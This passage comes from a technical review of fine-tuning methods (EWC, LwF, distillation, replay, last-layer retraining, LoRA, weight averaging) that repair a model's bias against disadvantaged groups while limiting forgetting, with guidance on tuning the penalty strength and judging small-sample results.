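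In the experiment that used standard Dutch and Flemish, EWC reduced the forgetting of Spanish about as much as that of English, even though only English data were available for the initial Fisher values. Retention data apparently don't have to cover everything the developer wants to keep, at least when the languages share most of a network.

In *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR*, Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a Whisper model on ten batches of schoolchildren's recordings, one after another. The final error rate was 21.1% with EWC and 22.3% with plain fine-tuning. This result is weaker than it looks, because the error rate was already 21.4% after the first batch. With EWC, it stayed at exactly 21.11% from the fifth batch to the tenth, so the penalised model had more or less stopped changing. Ahadzi and colleagues didn't test adult speech, so their results don't show whether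 EWC protects recognition of adults while a developer improves it for children.

### Giving the old model the right answer

The most promising recent result comes from a method related to LwF. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Dialect ASR*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) aimed to improve a speech recogniser on Chinese dialects without making it worse at Mandarin. For the last stage of training, they collected about 5,000 hours of dialect speech, favouring recordings on which the model made many errors, and included no Mandarin.

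Ordinary LwF would tend to preserve those errors. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving the frozen old model the correct transcript along with the recording. The new model receives the recording and generates its own transcription. At each step, the old model computes probabilities for the next token, and the new model learns to match them. These targets should be mostly right while retaining the old model's information about which alternatives are plausible. There is no separate loss on the correct labels.

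The table gives the percentage of wrong characters, averaged over several test sets.

| Method | Mandarin | Public dialect sets | 18 other dialect sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 3.40 | 13.16 | 13.30 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.43 | 12.89 | 12.95 |
| Distillation | 3.27 | 12.79 | 12.42 |

Distillation was better on every measure, and even improved results on Mandarin. The biggest gains were on hard dialects. The error rate on Hakka fell from 32.0% to 28.6%, although errors on Shanghai and Sichuan speech rose very slightly.

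The method changes two things at once, because the new model also trains on its own transcriptions instead of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test ordinary LwF or separate the two changes. They also used a learning rate ten times higher than in the earlier stages, which may have made plain fine-tuning forget more than necessary. Mixing in old data had also already prevented much of the forgetting. When they trained the released model mainly on dialects, its Mandarin errors rose from 3.46% to 5.16%. When they first trained it on 100,000 hours of mixed Mandarin and dialect speech, the same dialect training left them at 3.40%.

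Distillation can preserve the old model's errors when that model isn't given the correct answer. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) found this when reducing gender stereotypes in language models. A strong KL penalty kept the text coherent but could also limit the repair by holding the model close to its original, biased predictions.

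## Setting the penalty strength and checking the result

Several of the text and speech studies left the penalty strength untuned or chose it by corrective accuracy alone. To judge a repair, a developer has to measure its gains and losses over a range of penalty strengths.

### A tuning procedure

The developer needs validation data for choosing between models and separate test data for the final check, both with labelled examples from every group. The steps are then:

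1. Before any training, write down the largest acceptable loss for each advantaged group, say one percentage point.
2. Run plain fine-tuning at several learning rates, saving the model at regular intervals. This shows how large the repair can get and what it costs without a penalty.
3. Add the penalty and raise λ by factors of ten, from a value with no visible effect to one that blocks the repair. Try two or three learning rates at each λ, and save models at intervals here too.
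4. Plot the saved models, with advantaged-group accuracy on one axis and worst-group accuracy on the other.
5. Discard every model that breaks a limit, and choose the one with the best worst-group accuracy from the rest.
6. Repeat that training run with several random seeds, then measure the result once on the test data.

If the developer changes λ because of a disappointing test result, the test set has become validation data, and the developer needs fresh examples for the next check.

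The learning rate and stopping time belong in the sweep because they also limit forgetting. A run that stops early moves the weights less, so it tends to forget less and repair less, much like a run with a larger λ. A developer who tunes only λ can easily credit the penalty with a reduction in forgetting that a shorter run would have achieved.

The sweep over penalty strengths has to be wide. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) tried strengths from 1 to a billion for EWC and from 0.0001 to 300 for LwF, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For EWC, the useful part of that range depends on how the program computes the Fisher values.

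One plain fine-tuning run can help to find a suitable λ. *From Weights to Features* (2026), a study of language models, measures how far a model drifts without a penalty and then weights each penalty term to equal 5% of the ordinary loss at that drift. The same idea works in the earlier two-weight example, where plain fine-tuning gives an EWC penalty of 50.5 at λ = 1. The new loss starts at 4, so the penalty equals the starting loss at λ = 4/50.5, or about 0.08, which is close to the λ of 0.1 that gave a good compromise. Using 5% of the starting loss would give λ = 0.004, which hardly restrains the important weight, so this calculation is better for choosing the centre of a sweep than for replacing the sweep.

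### When one method really beats another

Suppose one repaired model scores 99% on the advantaged group and 80% on the disadvantaged group, while another scores 97% and 84%. Both may lie on the same trade-off curve, in which case changing λ would turn one result into the other. A method has the better curve if its worst-group accuracy is higher at every level of advantaged-group accuracy the developer would accept.

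There is also a baseline that needs no new training. For each input, the developer could pick the old model or the fine-tuned one at random. If the fine-tuned model handles a share w of the inputs, each group's expected accuracy is

$$a_{\text{mix}} = (1 - w)\, a_{\text{old}} + w\, a_{\text{new}}$$

This traces a straight line between the two models. Few people would deploy such a system, but a penalty that does no better than this line is of little use.

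LwF passes this check on Waterbirds. In the test results from Mansilla and colleagues, ordinary training scores 99.5% on the best group and 72.8% on the worst, and GroupDRO scores 98.6% and 82.6%. Sending 56% of the photographs to the GroupDRO model and the rest to the ordinary one would give about 99.0% and 78.2%. GroupDRO with LwF scores 99.0% and 81.6%, so adding LwF does more than partly restore the old behaviour. It is unclear whether it also beats GroupDRO with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop, because that comparison needs GroupDRO results at several settings and the test results include only one.

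### The Waterbirds grid

Mansilla and colleagues report a small sweep on validation data for GroupDRO with LwF, varying λ and the share of planned epochs spent on ordinary training before the repair. Each cell gives best-group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Ordinary training first | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of epochs | 99.1 / 82.2 | 99.1 / 80.9 | 99.3 / 78.7 | 99.6 / 77.5 |
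| 20% of epochs | 99.0 / 81.7 | 99.0 / 81.7 | 99.3 / 79.2 | 99.7 / 76.5 |
| 10% of epochs | 98.9 / 81.7 | 99.2 / 81.1 | 99.2 / 78.5 | 99.5 / 72.7 |

As λ increases from 0 to 10, best-group accuracy rises from about 99% to 99.6%, while worst-group accuracy falls from about 82% to between 72.7% and 77.5%. The amount of ordinary training matters little except at λ = 10, where the penalty keeps the network so close to its starting point that it can't recover from a poor start.

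Ordinary training gives a test accuracy of 99.5% on the best group, which can stand in for the old model's accuracy. If the developer accepts a loss of 0.5 points, any model with at least 99.0% on that group qualifies. Among these, the model trained with no penalty (λ = 0) has the highest worst-group accuracy, 82.2%, so it is the right choice. If the developer accepts a loss of only 0.2 points, the minimum rises to 99.3% and the best choice is λ = 1 after 20% of the epochs, with 79.2% on the worst group. Compared with using no penalty, this choice raises best-group accuracy by 0.2 points and lowers worst-group accuracy by 3.0 points.

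These choices of λ are sensitive to small changes in the floor. Raising the floor by a tenth of a point, to 99.2%, would change λ tenfold, to 0.1, and give a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, so a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by about 0.2 points. The downward trend in worst-group accuracy is easier to believe because it appears in all three rows.

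### The selection rule can decide the result

Mansilla and colleagues report selecting models by worst-group accuracy. On this grid, that rule selects λ = 0, because no positive λ raises worst-group accuracy in any row. They presumably used the best nonzero value for their LwF results. When a penalty is meant to protect the advantaged groups, a selection rule that leaves out those groups' accuracy will tend to set λ to zero.

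A criterion that combines the two groups' accuracies must set how much a point on one group counts relative to a point on the other. A weighted sum selects λ = 0 if a point on the best group counts for less than about nine points on the worst, and λ = 10 if it counts for more. It never selects a value in between. Weighting the groups by their size in the training data makes a point on the best group count for 62 points on the worst, which selects λ = 10, while equal weights select λ = 0. A fixed limit on accuracy losses is easier to explain to the people affected than such a weighting.

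Choosing by accuracy on the new data is common when the old data are gone. *A continual learning survey* (2019) sets out a procedure for this case:

1. Find the learning rate at which plain fine-tuning is most accurate on the new task.
2. Start the retention method with a very large λ.
3. Halve λ until accuracy on the new task is at least 80% of plain fine-tuning's.

Starting with a high λ suits EWC because its Fisher values are often tiny. But the 80% threshold is much too loose for a repair. In the first row of the grid, the threshold is 0.8 × 82.2, or 65.8%, so λ = 10 passes immediately. A model could also pass while doing worse on waterbirds on land than ordinary training, which scores 72.8% on the test set. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) uses 95%, which raises the threshold to 78.1%. At that level λ = 10 just fails, and the halving would probably stop somewhere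 between 10 and 1. For a repair, it makes more sense to require a share of the improvement, such as 80% of the gain from plain fine-tuning.

Choosing the penalty strength only by the gap between groups can select a model with very low accuracy. Park and Kim trained networks on digits with coloured backgrounds, two new digits at a time, and measured how much accuracy differed between backgrounds. Plain fine-tuning had by far the smallest disparity, 0.016, compared with 0.108 for training on all the data together. But its average accuracy was only 44.9%, compared with 94.4% for training on all the data. A network that recognised only the two latest digits at each stage would average about 46%, so plain fine-tuning had a small disparity mainly because it got the older digits wrong on every background.

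High average accuracy can also hide a large gap between subgroups. On a series of eight CelebA tasks in the 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, LwF had both the highest accuracy of the standard retention methods (95.5%) and the largest accuracy gap between men and women (29.4 points). Plain fine-tuning had an accuracy of 94.6% and a gap of 27.0 points, but the gaps varied enough between runs that the difference in gaps may be due to chance.

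All these rules except average accuracy need group labels on the validation data. When these labels are missing, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) suggests automatically splitting the validation set into parts with different shares of the minority group, then choosing the model that does best on its worst part. With its splitting method, the minority's share differed between parts by 28.7 percentage points on average. That may be enough to rank models, but a part's accuracy still understates any harm to the minority. If the minority makes up 40% of a part, a 10-point drop for the minority alone lowers that part's accuracy by only 4 points.

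Whatever the selection rule, the chosen setting's score on the data used to choose it is too optimistic. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, point out that many studies tuned their methods on the same data they used for the reported results. They tuned nine methods for learning new classes on one dataset, using the harmonic mean of final accuracy and average accuracy during training, and then tested the chosen settings on different classes. They ran more than 8,000 experiments, which also covered methods built on pretrained models. Most of the leading methods failed to match their published performance.

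### What a small group can show

If a model has accuracy p on n examples from a group, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 80% accuracy on 200 examples, the margin of error is ±5.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%. A gain of one or two points means two to four more correct answers. Reducing the margin to ±1 point would take about 6,100 examples.

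Comparing the old and repaired models on the same examples is more precise, because the examples on which they agree cancel out. The developer counts the errors that the repair fixed and the errors that it introduced. If it fixed 12 and introduced 8 on 200 examples, the gain is 2 points. But if fixes and new errors were equally likely, 12 or more of the 20 changes would be fixes about a quarter of the time. Even 4 fixes and no new errors could be luck. The smallest gain that passes the usual 5% significance test is 3 points, from 6 fixes and no new errors, so a single comparison on 200 examples cannot establish a gain of one or two points.

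Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise from training, but not the uncertainty from having few test examples, because every run is evaluated on the same ones. CelebA's standard test set has 180 blond men, so the 2.1-point gain from adding EWC to resampling amounts to about four images, however many runs are averaged.

When the best of many models is chosen by validation score, that score tends to be too high. If ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2.8 points, the highest will be about 4 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all ten are scored on the same examples. Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy was higher than test accuracy for models they selected this way, and they attribute the difference mostly to the small number of minority examples in the validation set.

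The same arithmetic applies to the limits on losses. For an advantaged group with 200 test examples, a one-point limit allows two extra errors, which is far too few to tell real harm from noise. The developer needs a larger sample of that group or must acknowledge that the test can detect only large losses.

### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too strong | Plain fine-tuning fits the corrective data, but the penalised run doesn't | Lower λ, or protect fewer examples |
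| Penalty too weak | Every group scores about the same as after plain fine-tuning | Raise λ by factors of ten |
| Gains only on the corrective format | Held-out corrective examples improve, but ordinary examples from the group don't | More natural corrective data |
| Harm to an intermediate group | The best and worst groups look fine while another group gets worse | A separate limit for every group |
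| Retained bias | Answers change when only the shortcut feature changes | Balanced data that break the shortcut |

The collapse onto a single label in the antonym experiment was an extreme case of a gain that existed only on the corrective set. A 2024 study by Lee and colleagues contains a subtler case. They trained a network to tell young faces from older ones in two tasks with opposite biases. In the first task, 99% of the young faces were women and 99% of the older ones were men, and the second task reversed this. They mixed all the data from the first task into the training on the second, so the two biases should have cancelled out.

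They did cancel when both tasks had the same mix of faces, leaving accuracy gaps between men and women of only about 3 points. But when everyone in the first task had a closed mouth and everyone in the second had a slightly open one, the gaps were 63 and 44 points. Among people with closed mouths, the network recognised 96% of the young women as young but only 31% of the young men. Among people with slightly open mouths, it recognised 37% of the young women and 88% of the young men. It had apparently learned to apply a different shortcut depending on whether the mouth was closed or slightly open.

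A repair could go wrong in the same way if the corrective photographs come from a different camera, or the corrective sentences all follow one template. The model can then drop the shortcut only for inputs that look like the corrective data. Mixing in old data won't necessarily prevent this, so the test set needs ordinary examples from the disadvantaged group.

Papers often report results for only the best and worst groups, so harm to an intermediate group, such as the loss of about 5 points for non-blond women on CelebA, is easy to miss.

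Park and Kim show that, for a small step, a training example widens the gap between two groups if its gradient has a positive dot product with the better-served group's gradient and a negative one with the other group's. A developer can get some warning before the repair starts by computing the same products between the gradients of the corrective data and those of every group. Park and Kim use only the last layer's gradients, which saves a lot of computing. They found that the approximation was poor when new classes first appeared and improved as training went on. The approximation holds only for small steps, so checking the dot products doesn't replace measuring each group after the repair.

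### Bias that passes between tasks

In the 2023 colour experiment described earlier, Lee and colleagues found that retention methods can carry a bias into a later task. In the most biased version, half of the classes had 99% of their training images in colour, and the other half had 99% in greyscale.

With plain fine-tuning, bias in the first task had only a small effect on the second. In the 2024 version of the study, changing only the colour made 11.53% of the correct answers on a balanced second task wrong when the first task was biased, compared with 10.72% when the first task was also balanced. The difference was bigger with EWC, LwF and the other retention methods, and mostly grew with the weight on retention.

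Bias also passed backwards from a biased second task to a balanced first one, where networks came to rely more on colour. Plain fine-tuning caused the largest increase, and stronger retention made it smaller. A large λ therefore helps to preserve the old model's shortcuts, while a small one lets shortcuts in the corrective data spread to what the model had already learned. No value of λ prevents both problems, so the developer has to check the old model and the corrective data for bias.

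The 2023 version includes an experiment with watermarks, which appear on many ImageNet photographs of cartons. The researchers stored all the data from the first task to make retention as strong as possible. Adding a watermark to images from the second task made 16.28% of the correct answers wrong if the first task had included cartons and 13.78% if it hadn't. With cartons in the first task, the network classified 4.02% of the images as cartons.

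When only a tenth of the old data was stored, the totals for the first task were almost identical whether the second task included cartons (29.36%) or not (29.44%). But with cartons included, the network mistook 5.69% of the watermarked images for cartons. This didn't show in the total because networks that have just learned new classes tend to overuse all of them. A developer should therefore check which wrong answers the model gives as well as how many.

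In a series of five colour tasks with LwF, the model's reliance on colour in the last task rose with the number of biased tasks before it. In a series of ten, bias from the first task could still affect the last one after nine balanced tasks, especially when retention was strong. Anyone who repairs the same model repeatedly should test each time for shortcuts learned earlier.

Removing the bias afterwards can itself cause forgetting. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Issues for Continual Learning in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, trained networks on a balanced task and then a biased one, applying a standard debiasing method to the second. The method reduced bias on the second task, but accuracy on the first dropped sharply. *Where is the Truth?* (2024) predicts mathematically that networks can often ignore spurious correlations when they train on all the tasks together, but have far more trouble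 doing so otherwise. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, found that overlooked biases push continually trained models towards shortcuts.

Combining retention with a repair loss helps somewhat. On ten colour tasks in the 2024 study, LwF alone had 67.8% accuracy, and changing the colour made 28.3% of its correct answers wrong. Adding GroupDRO reduced that share to 26.1%, but also lowered accuracy to 65.6%. Retraining only the last layer on 2,000 stored images, balanced by class and colour, did much better: it reduced the share to 18.0% and raised accuracy to 70.8%.

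That retraining can reduce accuracy more than the 2023 version suggested. On the CelebA tasks, it cut the gap between men and women under EWC from 28.4 to 16.0 points, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.5%. That version used only 160 stored images, so the developer has to apply the same limits to this kind of correction as to the repair itself.

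## Choosing between EWC, LwF and other repairs

Even a well-tuned penalty may not be the right repair. Neither EWC nor LwF needs group labels to compute its penalty, although every repair needs them for testing. In Mansilla and colleagues' experiments, LwF did better than EWC on chest X-rays, but neither was consistently ahead on the other two datasets. The choice therefore depends largely on what the developer still has and has the resources to do, and several simpler repairs compete with both.

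### What each method costs

*Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a study of heart ultrasound, points out that a hospital that can't keep old scans can still use the EWC or LwF penalty.

Memory matters mainly for large models. For the bird classifier, EWC or LwF adds well under 1 GB. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of an 8-billion-weight language model takes 16 GB. EWC adds 32 GB for the reference weights and the Fisher values, while LwF adds 16 GB for a frozen copy of the old model. Plain fine-tuning already takes at least 64 GB, because the usual optimiser also needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight.

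Fisher values can be too small to store in float16. Most of those in Kruengkrai and Yamagishi's model were below 10⁻¹⁰, and float16 rounds numbers that small to zero. The bfloat16 format also uses 16 bits but can represent them.

Storing the old model's outputs instead of a frozen copy saves no space for a model this size. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so storing its probabilities for a million tokens of text would take about 256 GB.

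| Method | What the developer needs | Extra memory, 8 billion weights | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Retention inputs or saved Fisher values | 32 GB | A pass over the retention inputs |
| LwF | Inputs on which to compare outputs | 16 GB, or stored outputs | One run of the old model per input |
| Mixing in old data | Some labelled old examples | None | Grows with the amount |
| Joint retraining | All the old data | None | A full training run |
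| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set, ideally balanced by group | Almost none | Very little |
| Low-rank updates (LoRA) | Nothing more | Less than plain fine-tuning | Little or none |
| Averaging with the old weights | The old weights | None | Almost none |
| Training on the model's own outputs | A way to grade answers, or correct examples | Up to 16 GB | Generating answers during training |

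Scholz and colleagues report training times for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On H200 GPUs, EWC took about 30 GPU-hours and a KL penalty about 25, so training time is a weak reason to prefer either. On older A100 GPUs, plain fine-tuning took 68 GPU-hours. Mixing in 909,000 general instructions raised that to 214, while mixing in 2,400 examples added no noticeable time.

### Eleven methods on one translation task

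Those times come from a September 2026 comparison of eleven ways to stop a language model from losing other abilities while it learns to translate better. Translation training poses the same problem as repairing a model for a disadvantaged group, because the new data are narrow and the developer wants to keep many of the model's other abilities.

Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight model on a million sentence pairs from Amharic, Arabic or Spanish into English, in 95 runs. Plain fine-tuning lowered the average score on eight general benchmarks by 6.3 to 8.1 points. At each method's best setting, the drop was at most 2.5 points with EWC and 5.2 to 6.6 with the KL penalty. A version of the penalty with a temperature of 5, which is closer to LwF, lost 5.4 points on Amharic. Across the full sweep, for almost every run with another method, some EWC setting gave better translations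 and preserved more general ability.

They then trained the 8-billion-weight model to translate between English and Spanish in both directions. The table gives the general average, then the percentage of English-to-Spanish translations that followed an instruction about tone (formal or informal) or about a person's grammatical gender. All the fine-tuned models shown translated about equally well, scoring 86.8 to 87.0 on COMET against 86.0 for the old model.

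| Method | General ability | Formality | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 66.8 | 86.6 | 51.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55.8 | 56.1 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 65.1 | 55.5 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty | 57.8 | 56.0 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 59.1 | 16.4 |
| Merging with a second model | 61.5 | 61.0 | 23.4 |
| Selective projection decay | 60.2 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Mixing in 909,000 general instructions | 60.0 | 59.5 | 19.2 |
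| Mixing in 800 general and 1,600 control examples | 60.6 | 95.1 | 78.4 |

EWC lost 1.7 points of general ability, compared with 11.0 for plain fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues print a score of 63.3 for EWC beside an example translation, but that score comes from a different run, which used Fisher values from a mix of general instructions and control examples.

On tone and gender, EWC did no better than plain fine-tuning, even with Fisher values computed from control examples. These values were distributed across the network's layers in nearly the same way as those from general instructions, so the choice of examples probably doesn't explain why EWC failed to help. On requests for a longer translation, the EWC model complied more often than the plainly fine-tuned one (37% against 24%), but its translation quality on those requests was much worse (74.3 against 83.7).

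Mixing in control examples raised both scores above the old model's, but only when the test used the same wording as the training requests. With different wording, accuracy was 53.8% on tone and 17.5% on gender, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Examples of one skill also didn't protect the other. Scholz and colleagues leave open whether more varied examples would fix this. A developer who relies on mixing should at least test with wording that isn't in the training data.

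Like overall accuracy in a group repair, the general average can stay high while one particular behaviour collapses.

Selective projection decay did better than its general average suggests. It needs no extra data, and it pulls a block of weights back towards its old values only when the gradient indicates that the current step is moving the weights in a worse direction. Its average is low mostly because its score on DROP, a reading test, fell from 61.5 to 27.1. Without DROP, it averages 64.9, against 65.5 for EWC and 67.6 for the old model. It is unclear why the DROP score fell so much, but the method is worth trying when a developer has no data to compute Fisher values from.

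This doesn't prove that EWC is better than LwF, because EWC's Fisher values were computed from 10,000 general instructions, whereas LwF's KL penalty compared outputs only on translations. Scholz and colleagues didn't run a fair test, which would compute the KL penalty on the same 10,000 instructions.

Data mixing is a fairer comparison because it took its instructions from the same source as EWC, and it preserved less general ability than EWC did. However, the answers to those instructions came from elsewhere, and training the Llama model to imitate those answers may itself have changed how it behaves.

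### Old data, or text that stands in for them

*Forgetting in Language Models* supplies part of the missing comparison by teaching the same 1-billion-weight Llama model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with about 200,000 examples. A KL penalty on general text almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three knowledge benchmarks. Ordinary training on that text, which came from another model's training data, caused more forgetting than using no protection. So the old model's probabilities can be a better target than the text itself, and LwF can preserve general ability if it compares outputs on general inputs. The study didn't include EWC, so it doesn't show whether EWC or LwF is better.

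The penalty worked equally well on text that the Llama model wrote itself. The researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced article titles, fairy tales, code and similar text. But for a group repair, such text will contain little from groups that were rare in the original training data, so the developer would need to add prompts about those groups or in their dialect.

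Replay can't add capacity to a network that has none left. In one experiment, a model with 6 million weights, first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever the penalty strength. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without that loss. Small commercial models can be trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so some of them may be hard to repair without losing existing abilities.

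When the original examples are available, mixing them into the new training data remains the strongest baseline, because joint training did well against both penalties in the earlier experiments. A small amount of old data can be enough, as Naik and colleagues showed with a few hundred sentence pairs.

In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (November 2026) tried EWC and replay on the same language models, which had 60 million weights. They fine-tuned the models on four datasets covering general instructions, mathematics and music. For replay, they replaced 10% to 30% of the new text with general text. For EWC, they tried λ from 1,000 to 40,000. Both methods reduced forgetting, but they were comparing optimisers and didn't rank EWC against replay.

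Its main result still matters for repairs because it shows that forgetting depends on how the old model was trained. After enough pretraining, models trained with AdamW, the standard optimiser, had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than models trained with the newer Muon, even though the Muon models started with a lower loss. With EWC or replay, AdamW models kept their advantage at large data budgets, with one exception under EWC. A λ or replay share that works for one old model may therefore give a different trade-off for another of the same size.

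*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that learn to control physical systems by trial and error. EWC reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it, and changing its settings made little difference. Agents with a store of past experience kept their old skills as long as the store held enough examples of those skills. The two methods were used in different kinds of agent, so the results don't compare them directly.

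### Retraining only the last layer

Sometimes the network has already learned the features it needs for the disadvantaged group, but its last layer combines them poorly. The bird classifier, for example, may detect both the bird and the background but rely too much on the background. The developer can then freeze everything except the last layer, reset that layer to random weights, and train it on examples that weren't used in the network's original training. For the bird classifier, that means training about 4,100 of more than twenty million weights.

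Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why retraining the last layer on new examples helps. They found that the gains came mainly from a better balance between groups in those examples. When the new examples had the same balance as the original training set, retraining the last layer didn't improve on ordinary training. Earlier work had found gains even in this case, which suggested that the method didn't need better-balanced data. Hill and colleagues also tested whether unseen examples help by giving the last layer more varied features to learn from, but their experiments didn't support this.

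The most effective version uses equal numbers from every group, so it needs group labels, but only for the small retraining set. Another version, automatic feature reweighting, does without them by giving more weight to examples that the old model finds difficult:

$$\omega_i \propto \frac{e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{n_{y_i}}$$

Here p̂_i is the old model's probability for the correct label, n_{y_i} is the number of examples with that label, and γ is a setting the developer tunes. With γ = 4, an example with a probability of 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with the same label and a probability of 0.9. The difficult examples tend to come from the disadvantaged groups, so this weighting approximates balancing the groups. It also gives extra weight to wrongly labelled examples, which a developer should check for.

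Last-layer retraining can't add abilities. If a speech recogniser's earlier layers don't separate two sounds of a dialect, no output layer will recover the difference. Freezing the rest of the network also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its existing abilities, since the last layer affects every prediction. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, last-layer retraining lowered accuracy by several points. If an advantaged group loses too much accuracy, the developer can average the old and new last layers. Because the layer is linear, this averages their logits exactly, and the developer can try many compromises without more training.

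The last layer can also be where forgetting happens. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sequences of classification tasks, each with new labels. They then retuned only the output layer, keeping the rest of the network frozen. This closed 96% to 99% of the gap to joint training for methods based on replay or distillation, but only about three quarters of it after plain fine-tuning. Most of the old knowledge was still in the network, but plain fine-tuning had damaged more of it than the other methods had.

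*A Deafening Silence*, by contrast, reversed less than 5% of forgetting by editing output weights afterwards. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer on task data and measured classification, not general text prediction. Training on new labels also biases the output layer strongly towards recent classes. Repairs don't normally cause this kind of bias, but they can when nearly all the corrective examples share one label, as in the antonym experiment. In that case, quickly retraining the output layer on examples with every label would be a sensible test.

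### Low-rank updates, averaging and frozen weights

The evidence that LoRA limits forgetting is mixed, though people often recommend it for that purpose. It roughly halved the loss of general ability in the 8-billion-weight Spanish model, but in the 1-billion-weight model the loss was about the same as with plain fine-tuning. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a 205-million-weight model learned less mathematics and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The Flemish speech recogniser that lost nearly all its English was also trained with LoRA.

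LoRA is still useful for saving memory. With LwF, it also removes the need for a second copy, because switching off the added matrices gives back the old model.

Averaging the weights of the old model and a fine-tuned one takes seconds:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1 - w)\,\theta^* + w\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

Averaging lets the developer try many values of w after a single training run, but it moves every weight by the same fraction, however much that weight matters. In the earlier two-weight example, averaging with w = 0.5 gives a new loss of 1.0 and an old loss of 12.6. EWC with λ = 0.1 reaches almost the same new loss with an old loss of 4.6.

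Results on real networks don't always match that example. In the Malaysian English study, averaging gave lower error rates than EWC on both kinds of speech, although it lost the new hesitation markers completely. Scholz and colleagues tested a related method that averages the translation model with a second model trained on general instructions. On the smaller Llama model, it kept more general ability than any method except EWC and EWC-DR. Simple averaging needs no extra training, so a developer should try it before anything more complicated.

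A stricter approach freezes the old weights and trains new ones. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) duplicated the units in a language model's feed-forward layers and halved their outgoing weights, so the larger model initially gave the same answers as the original. They then trained only the added weights, about 60% as many as the original model had. On a 1-billion-weight Gemma model, this matched plain fine-tuning on most of the new tasks, and accuracy on a common-sense test barely changed. Plain fine-tuning on translation reduced accuracy on that test almost to zero.

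That baseline is probably too weak. Adila and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate that Scholz and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. The larger model also needs more memory for as long as it stays in use. Freezing weights doesn't keep the outputs fixed, because the added weights contribute to every prediction. A group repair with a single set of labels could still lose accuracy for the advantaged groups.

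In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) froze only the parts of a network that mattered most to earlier data. The network reconstructs brain scans, and they trained it in turn on healthy ageing, dementia and related diseases, developmental and psychiatric conditions, and tumours. They measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a drop of 10 means the squared error has grown tenfold. In the main setup, the worst forgetting was 0.03 decibels with freezing, 5.93 with plain fine-tuning and 10.20 with EWC.

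EWC can therefore do worse than no protection, but the ranking depends on the measure. EWC had the highest final average (0.835) on structural similarity, which the training optimised, and freezing had the lowest (0.810). A developer needs to compare repairs against plain fine-tuning, using a measure that reflects what users care about.

### Training on the model's own outputs

All the methods so far start from fixed corrective answers. A language model can instead generate its own answers and learn from the good ones, which researchers call on-policy training. Reinforcement learning usually works this way.

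*RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, training dozens of 3-billion-weight models with different settings. For the same performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning forgot much less. The researchers also tried two other objectives to find out why, and found that the benefit came from training on the model's own answers. Training only on its own correct answers protected old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning, whereas penalising wrong answers while training on fixed data did not.

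The reason is that many tasks have several right answers, and some are closer to what the old model would have written. Suppose the old model gives two correct translations probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and spreads the other 0.6 over wrong ones. If the model is trained only on its own correct attempts, the two probabilities move towards 0.75 and 0.25, where the KL divergence from the old model is 0.92. If the corrective data always use the less likely translation, its probability moves towards 1, where the divergence is 2.30. *RL's Razor* proves that, of all distributions that are always correct, the one produced by filtering the model's own attempts has the smallest KL divergence from the old model.

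In the study's small image experiment, the divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Weight changes scaled by Fisher values explained only 58%, even though those values came from the old task. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. These results favour monitoring outputs over weights, but they don't mean LwF is the better penalty, because the KL penalty gave weak results in translation. The study also didn't cover the largest models or explain why the link exists.

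*Retaining by Doing* (2025) offers a complementary explanation, based on simulations with simple bell curves. Reinforcement learning forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning when the old model had several peaks, which is more like a language model with many skills. It forgot more when the old model had one peak. That is the result expected in theory, because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on a few good answers, while ordinary fine-tuning tries to cover every answer in the data.

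This advantage shrinks in many group repairs. A bird photograph has only one right label, so there is no closer correct answer to choose. If the old model almost never produces a right answer for the disadvantaged group, its own attempts give it little to learn from. On-policy training doesn't guarantee retention either, since agents in the trial-and-error experiments above learned only from their current behaviour and still forgot earlier tasks.

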